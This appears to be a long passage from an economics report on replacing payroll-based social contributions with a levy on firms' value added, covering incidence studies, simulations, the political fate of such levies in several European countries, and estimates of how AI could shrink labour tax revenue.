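Schratzenstaller and colleagues expect that in Austria, firms and their owners would bear part of a value-added contribution at first, because pay adjusts slowly, and workers would bear more of it later. They also cite the economist Cnossen, who argued in 2006 that firms bear such a levy because they do not add it to each price as they do VAT, though his argument does not rule out firms passing it on through lower wages.

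Foreign competition limits how far firms can raise prices, but it protects some customers better than others. According to Rürup's *Auswirkungen des Ersatzes der lohnbezogenen Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Sozialversicherung* (2018), replacing wage-based employer contributions in Germany would raise costs for property and housing, energy and farming. Farmers compete with imports, but landlords do not. Unless regulators stopped them, landlords and electricity suppliers could therefore pass on much of their increase to customers, including poor households, which spend a large share of their income on rent and power.

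### Why the models disagreed about jobs

The Bonn model of 1985 predicted that a value-added contribution would reduce German employment in the long run. Eitenmüller and Eckerle (2000), in *Umfinanzierung der Alterssicherung*, tended to find gains. The labour ministry of a government that opposed the levy had commissioned the first study, and the trade unions' Hans-Böckler-Stiftung had commissioned the second. But even unbiased models can easily give opposite results, because the net effect on jobs is a small difference between a gain and a loss.

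In Malinvaud's French example, a 3 per cent saving on labour costs and a 2 per cent levy on gross value added left labour 3 per cent cheaper relative to capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms respond. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use 1.5 per cent more labour for each unit of capital. Capital makes up about a third of costs, so if firms go on producing the same amount, the result is approximately

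job gain = elasticity × 3% × ⅓ = elasticity × 1%

If output falls, one has to subtract the fall:

job effect = elasticity × 1% − percentage fall in output

The gain is smaller with a net levy. If depreciation is a fifth of gross value added, the rate has to rise to 2.5 per cent. Labour then becomes only 0.5 per cent cheaper and capital 1 per cent more expensive, which halves the shift in relative costs.

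| Elasticity of substitution | Gross levy, output unchanged | Gross levy, output 0.5% lower | Net levy, output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology fixes the mix) | 0 | −0.5% | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.3% | −0.2% | +0.15% |
| 0.9 | +0.9% | +0.4% | +0.45% |

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor matters a great deal here. Gechert and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to about 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and weaknesses in method. Bäcker was too pessimistic when he argued that technology largely fixes how many workers a plant needs, but the corrected figure is closer to his view than to that of the levy's supporters.

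The fall in output also depends on the elasticity, because firms that switch easily to labour give up more investment. If capital is fully mobile and wages adjust until employment is back where it started, the percentage fall in the capital stock is three times the elasticity. Output then falls by just enough to cancel the job gain. At an elasticity of 0.3, capital falls by 0.9 per cent and output by 0.3 per cent.

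Models that stop after five years, or in which capital moves only slowly, therefore tend to show extra jobs, while those that follow mobile capital for decades tend to show none. Employment can even end up lower than before if unions win higher pay during the early hiring and keep it after investment has fallen. A gross levy makes employment rise and fall more.

### An Austrian simulation over time

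Berger, Strohner and Thomas (2017), in *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe bremst Investitionen und Wohlstand*, traced this sequence for Austria with a general equilibrium model, which calculates wages, prices, investment and employment together. The levy they modelled had a net base like Italy's IRAP and replaced part of the employers' contribution for family benefits. It shifted a billion euros a year in tax from payrolls to profits and interest.

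| Change compared with no reform | Year 2 | Year 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +0.10% | +0.03% | −0.01% |
| Low-skilled employment | +0.17% | +0.13% | +0.15% |
| High-skilled employment | +0.04% | −0.10% | −0.32% |
| Net hourly pay | +0.29% | +0.03% | −0.09% |
| Investment | −1.02% | −0.76% | −0.74% |
| Household consumption | −0.06% | −0.10% | −0.10% |
| GDP | +0.05% | −0.12% | −0.24% |

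In this model, hourly pay rises at first because employers pass on part of their saving. After ten years the gain has almost gone, and in the long run workers earn slightly less than if nothing had changed, so they eventually bear the whole levy on profits.

Most of any value-added levy still falls on wages. The French finance ministry estimated that 23 per cent of a net levy falls on capital. If that is right, the government would have to replace more than 4 billion euros of payroll contributions to shift 1 billion onto capital.

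Berger and colleagues reject the levy because it reduces investment and growth without creating jobs, but their figures could support a milder judgement. Consumption falls by less than half as much as GDP, since part of the lost output would have gone into investment. Low-skilled workers, whom the levy's supporters worried about most, keep a small gain in employment. Berger and colleagues also report that productivity falls by 0.57 per cent in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.24 per cent fall in GDP and almost unchanged employment.

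Rürup's German simulation was more favourable, showing more jobs, no lasting damage to investment and no significant effect on growth. One reason may be how it treated the state, which saves money as an employer when contributions move to value added. If public employers keep the saving, a switch that is neutral overall still raises what private firms pay. Rürup ran a separate scenario in which the state spends more. If the public sector used a significant part of its saving to support growth and employment, he considered the switch realistic even without large job losses.

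Machine prices, which Scherf examined in 1987, also matter. Machinery makers were among the likely winners in Germany, so they could have lowered their prices, and capital would have become less expensive than a calculation for a single firm implies. Imported machines would not have become cheaper.

Nearly all these models also assume that the reform is permanent. In his report for the Conseil d'analyse économique, Malinvaud called stable and credible rules a precondition for any effect, because employers plan around the costs they expect. He thought such a reform would need ten or twenty years to work. Denmark abolished its levy after four years, and Italy began narrowing the base of IRAP after nine. A firm that expects such changes will not alter how it produces, so the extra hiring and lost investment that the models predict may not occur.

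### What happens to pay when payroll contributions change

The models' long-run results depend on workers bearing payroll contributions through lower wages. Economists can test this where a government changes the contribution rate for some workers but not others.

Sweden cut employers' contributions for young workers from 31 to 15 per cent of wages, which lowered the cost of employing someone on a wage of 100 by 12 per cent, from 131 to 115. If employers had passed on the whole saving, young workers' pay would have risen by about 14 per cent (131 ÷ 115). *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) used administrative records to compare young workers with slightly older ones who did not qualify, and found no effect on young workers' relative pay. According to the working-paper version, the cut covered workers aged 26 or under, and their relative pay had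 still not risen after six years.

After a 12 per cent cut in labour costs, young people's employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them lost or left their jobs. The effect was larger where youth unemployment had been high. If half the age group had been working before, employment would have risen by 4 to 6 per cent, or 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in labour costs.

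That is a little below the 0.6 that Malinvaud took from econometric studies, and far below the 3.4 per cent that Benzarti and Harju found at the Finnish depreciation threshold. German forecasters have used values similar to the Swedish one. Ehrentraut, Moog and Limbers (2017) estimated in *Gesamtwirtschaftliche Auswirkungen steigender Beitragssätze in der Sozialversicherung und Finanzierungsalternativen* that each extra percentage point of contributions reduces German employment by about 90,000 jobs, or roughly 0.2 per cent. If employers pay half of the extra point, their labour costs rise by about 0.4 per cent, so the implied response is around 0.5. Their consultancy, Prognos, carried out this study for employers' associations and the 2000 study for the union foundation. Employers could use the claim that payroll contributions reduce employment to demand lower spending, and unions could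 use it to demand a different base.

Owners of Swedish firms did not keep all of the savings. Firms with many young employees saved the most, and their employment, capital, sales and profits grew, apparently more so if they had been short of credit. These firms also raised pay for all their workers, young and old. Saez and colleagues interpret this as rent sharing, in which a firm shares some of its extra money with all its workers.

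A company may find it awkward to pay a 26-year-old more than a 27-year-old for the same job, so a contribution cut for everyone might raise wages more than this age-limited one did. Comparing the age groups also can't reveal a pay rise that both received.

Who bears a contribution also depends on whether it earns the worker a benefit. In the French reforms that Bozio and colleagues studied, workers bore the full cost of contributions that earned them a benefit, but only a limited share of the others. This strengthens the case for moving health and family contributions to a new base first, since employers seem to bear these as a cost of hiring. It also casts doubt on models in which workers end up paying every payroll charge.

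The French finding does not show what would have happened in West Germany, because contributions and pensions rose together in France. The SPD's plan would have stopped basing the employer's contribution on wages while leaving pensions unchanged.

### How far business taxes reach wages

Germany's local business tax offers a test of the other half of the switch. Berger and colleagues describe it as what remains of an older value-added levy, which combined taxes on business income and payrolls until Germany abolished the payroll part. Municipalities set their own rates, so economists can compare places that raised the tax with places that did not.

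*Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, 2018) examined 6,800 such changes over twenty years. It concluded that workers bear about half of the tax through lower wages, and that low-skilled, young and female employees bear more than others. For US states, *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (Suárez Serrato and Zidar, 2016) put the owners' share at about 40 per cent and the workers' at 30 to 35 per cent, with landowners accounting for the rest.

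These taxes are local, so they are an imperfect guide to a national levy. A company can move to another town more easily than to another country, which should shift more of a local tax onto workers. But workers can also move to another town, which limits how much of the tax they bear.

The 2017 US federal tax cut was larger for ordinary corporations than for those whose owners pay the tax personally. *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax* (2022), by Kennedy and colleagues, compared the two groups. Investment and employment rose in the companies with the larger tax cut, but only the best-paid tenth of their employees earned more, and managers gained the most. The German result differs on which workers are affected, perhaps because firms share a tax cut with the staff they most want to keep and recover a tax increase from those least able to refuse.

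A rough calculation combines the evidence on payroll and business taxes. The French finance ministry estimated that 35 per cent of a gross levy falls on capital. For every 100 euros of contributions moved to value added, the charge on labour therefore falls by 35 euros and the charge on capital rises by 35. What workers gain depends on how much of each change reaches their pay:

| Share of the payroll cut that reaches pay | Share of the capital charge that comes out of pay | Change in total pay, euros |
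|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0 |
| All | Half | +17.5 |
| Half | Half | 0 |
| None | Half | −17.5 |

The top row is the textbook small open economy, in which the switch does not raise wages. Supporters need a result like the second row, or must rely on new jobs. The bottom row combines the Swedish result for relative pay with the German one for business taxes, and existing employees lose. It is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores the pay rises that Swedish firms gave their whole staff.

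If firms share savings and losses with their staff in similar proportions, the third row is the most plausible. Pay then depends on the firm's total bill, whatever base the government uses to calculate it. Construction workers would gain and power company workers would lose, while the average split between wages and profits would hardly change.

### What remains of the old claims

Bäcker judged the overall effect to be small in *Viel Lärm um wenig?* ("Much ado about little?"), his essay in the issue by Krupp and colleagues. His verdict has held up well, as later models still show employment changing by only a few tenths of a per cent, though this is partly because most of them tested small reforms. Replacing all Austrian employers' charges with an 11.6 per cent levy would make labour about 23 per cent cheaper relative to capital, more than seven times the shift in Malinvaud's example. Even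 with an elasticity of 0.3, firms would want roughly 2 per cent more workers to produce the same output, and investment would also fall much further.

The large effects on particular sectors are more certain, because they follow from the share of each sector's value added that goes to insured wages. Energy companies would pay more and construction firms less, even in models with quite different assumptions about capital and wages.

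The claim that owners alone would bear the added charge is much weaker. The evidence on business taxes suggests that they would bear a substantial part, perhaps half, which is more than the simplest theory of mobile capital predicts. The study that the Bundestag's research service summarised in 2025 said the levy would, on paper, redistribute income from capital to labour, but left open how it would actually affect distribution.

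Some opponents went further and said the levy would spare capital and hit the poor like a rise in VAT. They also objected to how pensions would distribute the money, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages recorded in *Entwicklung der steuerfinanzierten Bundeszuschüsse* (2006). If everyone helped to fund pensions through higher prices while pensions still depended on past wages, a cleaner would help to pay for a retired manager's pension that was larger than her own would ever be. The first objection goes beyond the evidence, since owners seem to bear part of such taxes. The second holds to the extent that the levy raises prices, and it applies equally to pensions funded from VAT.

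## Why governments refused, narrowed or repealed these levies

Most models predicted only small effects on jobs and pay, which hardly explains why governments rejected or withdrew so many of these levies. The main cases ended as follows:

| Country and years | Base | Enacted? | Outcome | What governments used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1979–1989 | Gross value added | No | Pension contributions stayed on wages | Larger federal subsidy, later energy taxes |
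| Austria, 1983–2017 | Gross, later net value added | No | The planned pilot never began | A lower payroll contribution, with public budgets covering the gap |
| France, 1997–2006 | Gross or net value added | No | The government dropped it after sceptical advice | General income levy (CSG) and VAT revenue |
| Finland, 1973–2009 | Wages, at a rate that rose with depreciation | Yes | Repeal from 2010 | Borrowing, then energy taxes |
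| Denmark, 1988–1991 | Sales minus purchases, as for VAT | Yes | Abolition shortly before an adverse court ruling | Higher VAT |
| Italy, since 1998 | Net value added | Yes | In force, but mostly without permanent employees' wages since 2015 | Corporation tax recovers part of the loss |
| France, since 2010 (CVAE, for local government) | Gross value added | Yes | Repeated rate cuts, with abolition due in 2030 | A share of VAT revenue |
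| France, since 1991 (CSG) | Household income | Yes | In force | – |
| Germany, since 2007 | Consumption (VAT) | Yes | In force | – |
| France, 2012 (social VAT) | Consumption | Yes | Repeal before it took effect | Tax credit for employers, partly funded from VAT |

### Losers who fought and winners who did not

A few firms that stand to lose a lot usually lobby harder than many firms that each gain a little. Energy companies and banks were likely losers in most of the models, so their lobbying could explain the refusals. This explanation is more convincing for the Austrian plan to replace all employers' charges, which would have cost power companies a third of their operating surplus, than for West Germany, where the sums were on average well under 1 per cent of turnover.

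The Finnish levy lasted more than 36 years even though its losses were highly concentrated. Only about 7,800 private firms, or 7 per cent of the total, paid the higher rates at the end, and the final step of the repeal saved them an average of about 37,000 euros each in 2010. In Italy the gains were spread more widely, with two fifths of companies benefiting when the government narrowed the base in 2015.

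West German manufacturers would probably have paid less under the machine contribution, but employers still opposed it outright. One likely reason is that they did not expect the saving to last. The promise to raise no extra money covered only the first year, so an engineering company could expect a modest saving at first and perhaps a higher rate afterwards. If so, distrust of the promise did more to unite employers than the losses of a few industries.

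Some West German supporters wanted to give tax relief to the industries that would lose from the switch. Bäcker objected, in the issue by Krupp and colleagues, that public budgets as a whole would then lose money to business. For example, if a revenue-neutral switch saved some firms 1 billion marks and cost others 1 billion, and the government refunded half of the losers' increase, companies would together pay 500 million marks less than before, at the treasury's expense.

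### What carried the levies that passed

A revenue-neutral switch brought in no new money, so few people had a strong reason to campaign for it. The value-added and depreciation levies that became law offered somebody an immediate gain:

- Finland raised extra money for pensions and housing benefits and left many small firms' rates alone.
- Denmark left businesses better off overall.
- Italy abolished several unpopular charges at once and gave the regions a tax of their own.
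- France's CVAE replaced part of a local tax that had fallen mainly on equipment and buildings.

In three of these four cases, the new levy was part of a package that removed older charges on business. Centre-right governments introduced the Danish and French levies and presented them as help for companies. Social democrats and trade unionists in West Germany and Austria had presented a levy on much the same base as a way to tax machines or profits. Employers were more willing to accept a levy on value added when it came with relief from other charges than when it was presented as a way to correct their behaviour.

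Economic trouble is a less reliable explanation. Weak competitiveness helped the Danish government win support for its levy in 1987, but Finland repealed its levy during a recession to encourage investment. Shortage of money has done more to preserve existing levies, as in France, where parliament twice postponed abolishing the CVAE. Germany raised VAT, which it already collected, to reduce its deficit in 2007.

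Few people defended these levies once they were in force. When Finnish employers stopped paying for pensions, the state took over the cost and pensioners kept their pensions. French local authorities received VAT revenue in place of the CVAE. If a government replaces the revenue from a tax, the people who depend on that revenue have little reason to defend the tax, but the firms that pay it still want it repealed.

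Employers especially resented paying the Italian and French levies in years when they made a loss. They also owed payroll contributions in those years, but were used to treating them as part of the wage.

### Exemptions and control over the money

Farmers, small firms and landlords all had a claim to special treatment under the value-added contribution, and banks needed special rules. Denmark, Finland and France still enacted levies, and all three spared many small firms. Exemptions win over some opponents, but they also create new ones because they shrink the base and raise the rate for everyone else.

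The link between contributions and benefits probably mattered more. The Finnish levy paid for basic pensions and the Italian one mainly for health care, where the link is weak, and the charges that Denmark replaced were not based on wages. The West German reformers started with earnings-related pensions, where the objection was strongest. However, Austrian supporters later turned to family benefits and still failed, so choosing a branch with a weak link was not enough.

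West German opponents of the machine contribution also worried about who would control the money. Bäcker thought the pension insurers might lose control of their revenue if tax offices had to assess the contribution. But he doubted that any form of funding was safe from politicians. A government could cut a federal subsidy, change the rule that set it, or freeze employers' contributions and raise only those of employees. Independence is therefore a poor reason to prefer the subsidy that West Germany chose, since it also made the insurers depend on the federal budget.

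### The name and the alternatives

The label "machine tax" probably did some harm in Austria, as Weissenböck argued, but supporters used similar language. Bäcker observed that the slogan about robots and computers paying contributions was effective in winning approval.

The levies that passed had dull names, such as "labour market contribution" in Denmark and "regional tax on productive activities" in Italy. Finland's employer contribution, which came closest to penalising machinery, was called a national pension contribution. The French *cotisation sur la valeur ajoutée* also had a dull name, but it failed. A dull name may help a levy pass, but it is not enough if employers distrust the levy and nobody urgently needs it.

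Easier alternatives explain more of the refusals. VAT already had rates, returns and inspectors, and it did not burden exporters. Bäcker himself remarked that anyone who wanted to raise money from value added might as well raise VAT instead of adding a new contribution. Energy taxes and larger budget subsidies also required no new way of measuring a firm's value added.

These alternatives also met opposition, as the CSG and social VAT did in France, but they were easier to introduce than a levy whose yield, effects and legal position were all in dispute.

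A charge on profits and depreciation also went against the trend in business taxation. Between 1960 and 1985, corporation tax fell from 9.5 to 7.0 per cent of West German tax revenue, and the local business tax from 9.9 to 6.8 per cent. Bäcker used these figures to argue that the left should concentrate on ordinary profit taxes. The trend may also help explain why a government that was already cutting company taxes would not want a new one.

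### Inquiries in Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands

Sweden's Social Democrats proposed a general tax on production factors in January 1979, with support from the trade union federations LO and TCO. It became known as *proms*, after *moms*, the Swedish word for VAT. Ehrenberg's main concern was automation, but supporters of *proms* mainly wanted to rely less on income tax, with its high marginal rates and many deductions, and to reach capital income that employers' contributions missed.

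The net base of the proposed Swedish production factor tax would in practice have been companies' taxable profits, with some adjustments, plus the wages on which they already paid contributions. Normann (1979), writing from industry's research institute in *Om behovet av en allmän produktionsfaktorskatt*, conceded that the tax would probably be fairer than VAT or payroll contributions for a fairly long time, but expected it to do more harm than either to trade and investment. He also noted that Sweden had halved the real tax burden on company profits since the early 1950s to encourage growth, mainly by letting firms put profits into tax-free investment funds. The proposal would have ended that relief.

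Supporters opposed refunding the tax for exports. They wanted the tax to hold down wages and profits instead of raising prices, because higher prices would lead to new pay claims. Normann replied that exporters could not raise their prices and would lose profits at first, while firms protected from foreign competition could pass the tax on. The Social Democrats hoped to avoid this by timing increases in the tax to match wage negotiations and cutting income tax, so that unions would accept smaller pay rises. But Normann noted that if wages absorbed the whole tax, it would no longer redistribute anything from capital to labour.

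Normann (1979), in *Förtydliganden om "promsen" och några alternativ*, recommended a flat tax on household income with few deductions, because people move abroad less readily than capital. France introduced a similar tax, the CSG, twelve years later. The Swedish state set up a committee on such gross taxes but gave it very little time. Hulgaard (1980) presented the committee's preliminary report in *Bruttoskatter*.

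*Proms* did not pass partly because the Swedish Social Democrats were in opposition when they proposed it. But they did not introduce it after returning to government in 1982 either, much as the SPD did not pursue the value-added contribution after 1998. The Swedish case also weakens the argument about labels, since *proms* was named after VAT, not machines.

Belgian economists asked as early as 1976 whether contributions could be based on firms' value added. Belgium's planning bureau published a paper on social security finance in 1981, and Dutch economists compared a levy on net value added with other options the following year. The idea appealed to researchers in both countries, although the machine tax had never become as prominent a party dispute there as in West Germany or Austria. *The 'Maschinenbeitrag' Debate in Europe* (1988) reviewed the main empirical studies from several countries.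 It found the levy's benefits for the economy and public budgets very uncertain and recommended moving towards tax financing instead. Belgium and the Netherlands both kept payroll contributions.

### The European Parliament's vote in 2017

The European Parliament considered a robot tax without specifying a rate, a base or what any particular firm would owe. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat, raised the idea in a draft report in May 2016. According to Social Europe's *Taxing The Robots?* (2017), the draft suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for the purposes of tax and social contributions. Such reporting would have faced the same measurement problem as the tax on AI productivity gains that the SPD discussed in 2026.

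In January 2017, the committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux 2017) cautiously proposed that the EU examine a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using and maintaining a robot, to help fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. It mentioned the threat to pension contributions but also acknowledged that robots might not automatically replace jobs. The day before the vote, the MEP Reda (2017), in *Ensuring people’s self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence*, drew attention to the report's call for a wider discussion of whether tax and social systems were sustainable.

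On 16 February 2017, Parliament adopted the resolution on robotics but rejected the robot tax, a decision the robotics industry welcomed (Insurance Journal, 2017). The resolution asks the Commission to analyse how different scenarios would affect the viability of social security (European Parliament, 2017). Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017).

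Agence Europe gives the result as 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Both counts are for the whole resolution, so they do not show how many members opposed a robot tax.

Passing the proposal would not have made any company owe tax, because the resolution did not bind the Commission and EU tax laws need every member state's agreement. Opponents were therefore resisting what an inquiry might lead to. Dallinger's equally vague proposal had met similar resistance in Austria. But members of the European Parliament did not have to fund pensions, so their vote is weak evidence of what a finance minister would do in a crisis.

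### Limits of the comparison

There are only about a dozen cases, and some influenced others. The Austrian unions took up a West German idea, and the European court case about Italy's tax affected the French debate. Several explanations also fit the same refusal. For example, VAT was easier to collect, safer under European law and better for exporters than a value-added contribution, and comparing the cases cannot show which advantage mattered most.

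The wages that fund social insurance did not collapse in any of these countries. The labour share fell in West Germany in the early 1980s, but France's was stable when it considered the levy in 2006, and Austria was not losing insured jobs in 2016. Supporters were asking employers to accept a new levy because of a loss that might come later, while governments could still cover their shortfalls by adjusting existing taxes.

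## How much labour tax revenue AI could remove

According to the European Commission (2026), taxes and social contributions on labour made up 51.5 per cent of EU tax revenue in 2024, compared with 26.8 per cent from consumption and 21.6 per cent from capital. Total tax revenue was 39.4 per cent of GDP, so labour taxes were equal to about 20 per cent of GDP. Labour taxes grew by 6.6 per cent that year, faster than taxes on consumption or capital, because pay was rising and the job market was strong.

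Governments also have political reasons to tax wages. In its *Annual Report on Taxation 2026*, the Commission explains that governments in need of money rely more on labour taxes because they have several politically feasible ways to raise them. Replacing social contributions with income tax does little to reduce this dependence, since most income tax also comes from pay. Across the OECD, social contributions supplied 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax another 23.7 per cent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*.

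In *Financing of Social Protection* (2026), the OECD says that most countries fund social protection mainly from labour income. It expects ageing, and possibly technology that replaces workers, to put pressure on this source, but considers AI's effects on jobs and wages uncertain.

### From a lower labour share to a lower tax yield

Suppose GDP is 100, labour income is 50, and the government takes an average of 50 per cent of labour income in taxes and contributions. If the labour share falls by 10 points, labour income drops to 40 and the government loses 5. If the missing 10 turns up as capital income taxed at 20 per cent, 2 come back, leaving a net loss of 3. In general,

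net loss = fall in labour income × tax rate on labour − rise in taxable capital income × tax rate on capital

If all the lost pay becomes capital income in the same country, the lost tax revenue equals the fall in labour income times the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, here 10 × 30 per cent.

Actual gaps are smaller. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) calculated average tax rates for 2023, counting both employers' and employees' contributions as taxes on labour. The last column applies the formula to these rates.

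| | Tax on labour income | Tax on capital income | Net loss if the labour share falls by 10 points (% of value added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 40.4% | 19.8% | 2.1 |
| Denmark | 36.0% | 21.8% | 1.4 |
| Finland | 39.5% | 19.4% | 2.0 |
| France | 39.0% | 27.4% | 1.2 |
| Germany | 36.0% | 18.5% | 1.8 |
| Italy | 44.2% | 19.9% | 2.4 |
| EU-27 | 37.0% | 19.6% | 1.7 |

Denmark pays for far more of its welfare state from general taxes than Germany does, yet both take 36 per cent of labour income. France would lose the least because it taxes capital more heavily than the others. Italy's gap is large partly because these figures count self-employed people's earnings as capital income.

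The net loss understates the problem for social insurance funds. In the example with a loss of 5, the 2 recovered goes to the treasury, so the pension and health funds lose their full share of the 5 unless the government transfers some of the money to them.

### Growth, falling wages and income that goes abroad

The same lost pay can have quite different effects on the budget, depending on what happens to output and where the income goes. In this example, the government always takes 50 per cent of labour income and 20 per cent of capital income:

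| | Start | Output grows, wages stand still | Wages fall, output stands still | Income moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 125 | 100 | 90 |
| Labour income | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Capital income | 50 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Labour share | 50% | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Labour taxes | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Capital taxes | 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Total revenue | 35 | 40 | 32 | 30 |

If output grows while wages stand still, revenue rises from 35 to 40, so the government can keep paying for what it provides now. But the economy grows by a quarter and revenue by only a seventh. If spending also grows by a quarter, from 35 to 43.75, the government is 3.75 short.

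If wages fall and output stands still, the government has 3 less than before, and more people are likely to need its help.

Income moves abroad when, for example, firms stop paying staff 10 and instead pay a foreign AI supplier 10 for the same work. The state collects no capital tax on this income, so it loses the full 5 in labour tax. GDP also shrinks, so the measured labour share falls by only 6 points. Anyone who tracks only the labour share will therefore underestimate the revenue loss in this case, which is the largest of these cases.

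### A European estimate

Bastani and his co-authors, economists at Uppsala University, also modelled how AI would affect EU budgets. In their model, work consists of many tasks, and AI lets machines perform more of them. In the benchmark scenario, the machines' share of tasks rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, roughly as much as the global corporate labour share fell between 1975 and 2012.

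The economists measure the effect on the budget deficit at unchanged tax rates. They compare a government that lets public services grow with demand with one that keeps services at their present level. Varying how much capital is available, and who owns it, produces versions of the three situations above:

| EU-27 benchmark scenario | Wages | Deficit if services grow with demand (points of value added) | Deficit if services stay fixed (points of value added) |
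|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can get as much capital as they want, and residents own it | +2.8% | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| The amount of capital cannot grow | About −9 to −10% | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own the added capital and pay tax at home | +2.8% | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own the added capital and pay tax where firms use it | +2.8% | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In the first row, output grows by 12 per cent when services follow demand, but wages hardly move. The simple formula accounts for nearly all of the 0.87-point rise in the deficit, since a 4.5-point fall in the labour share times the 17.4-point tax gap gives about 0.8. Among the six countries in the earlier table, the rise ranges from 0.59 points in France to 1.20 in Italy. Public services could still grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent.

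The second row is close to the case in which wages fall and output does not change. The deficit rises by less than in the first row because public services employ many people, whose pay also falls. Receipts from labour taxes would still drop by about 9 per cent, which would be a problem for a fund whose payments were fixed in euros.

Foreign-owned capital is probably the most worrying part for Europe, because the companies with the strongest AI models are mostly American and Chinese. Whether a country can tax the profits that foreign owners earn there accounts for the difference between 2.9 and 0.8 points.

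All these figures exclude unemployment, because the model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work. It also assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. Bastani and colleagues calculate that in the benchmark scenario, the cost of these benefits would fall by 2 points of value added if they rose only with prices, or by 1.5 points if they rose with wages. Either saving would more than cover the 0.87-point rise in the deficit, but only because pensioners' benefits would grow more slowly than the economy.

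If a pension scheme's payments follow wages and its number of contributors stays the same, contributions and pensions rise and fall together, so a lower labour share does not open a gap between them. A gap appears when there are fewer contributors for each pensioner, or when wages fall and pensions do not. Job losses therefore threaten a wage-indexed scheme more than slow pay growth does.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) found a similar pattern for the United States in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In one of their scenarios, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, and workers and owners share the gains in proportion to their incomes. After thirty years, federal debt is lower by 39 percentage points of GDP than it would otherwise be. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending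 growing more slowly than the economy. The economists doubt that politicians would let spending lag for so long. In their most severe scenario, there are 6 per cent fewer workers and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital.

### From no loss to 15 per cent of revenue

Other forecasts differ more widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about jobs. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the Windfall Trust, simulates six scenarios for an average OECD country. Total revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the best case and 15 per cent lower in the worst. After the cost of supporting displaced workers, the worst loss is 28 per cent. Besides lower-taxed profits and income that goes abroad, the paper counts gains that reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which produce no taxable income.

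A loss of 15 per cent of tax revenue would equal about 5 per cent of GDP, based on the OECD average tax take of 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024 (OECD, 2025). At average EU tax rates, the labour share would have to fall by almost 30 percentage points to cause such a loss if all the income shifted away from labour stayed taxable at home (5.1 ÷ 0.174), or by about 14 points if governments could tax none of it (5.1 ÷ 0.37). This worst case is plausible only if AI replaces workers on a far larger scale than earlier technologies did, or if much of the shifted income goes untaxed.

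*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats change on this scale as a serious possibility but does not predict when it will come. In the first of its two stages, AI displaces workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems might run companies and reinvest nearly everything, leaving little pay, consumption or taxable profit. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that taxation will have to move away from labour. They offer a framework for choosing taxes and do not estimate lost revenue. Their formal model covers an extreme version of the first stage, in which nobody earns a wage.

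The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, takes the opposite view. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they did after earlier inventions. The US labour share has mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent since the 1950s. Long calculates that for tax revenue to stay below its starting level, the labour share would have to fall to about 52 per cent within a year and to about 21 per cent within ten years.

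The historical argument is serious, but the calculation sets far too low a standard for revenue. Its figures imply that GDP grows by a little over 4 per cent a year, including inflation, so after ten years the economy is about half as large again in dollars. Revenue that had stayed at its starting level would have fallen from 17 to about 11 per cent of GDP, while prices, pensions and nurses' pay would have risen. Long also uses a 17 per cent tax rate on labour, which appears to leave out payroll taxes and is less than half the European average. However, the calculation also leaves out tax on the profits that replace wages, which overstates the loss.

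European officials have mostly described the opportunity and the risk without estimating the size of either. In September, OECD head Mathias Cormann argued that AI could raise productivity, wages and living standards if Europe adopted it quickly. Euronews published his argument in *OECD chief* (2026), under a headline about a "fiscal dividend". Such a dividend is much easier to get if wages rise along with productivity.

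### Work and pay at the end of 2026

AI systems have become far better at paid work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

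Employment has changed much less. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one American job in 750. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its earlier trend.

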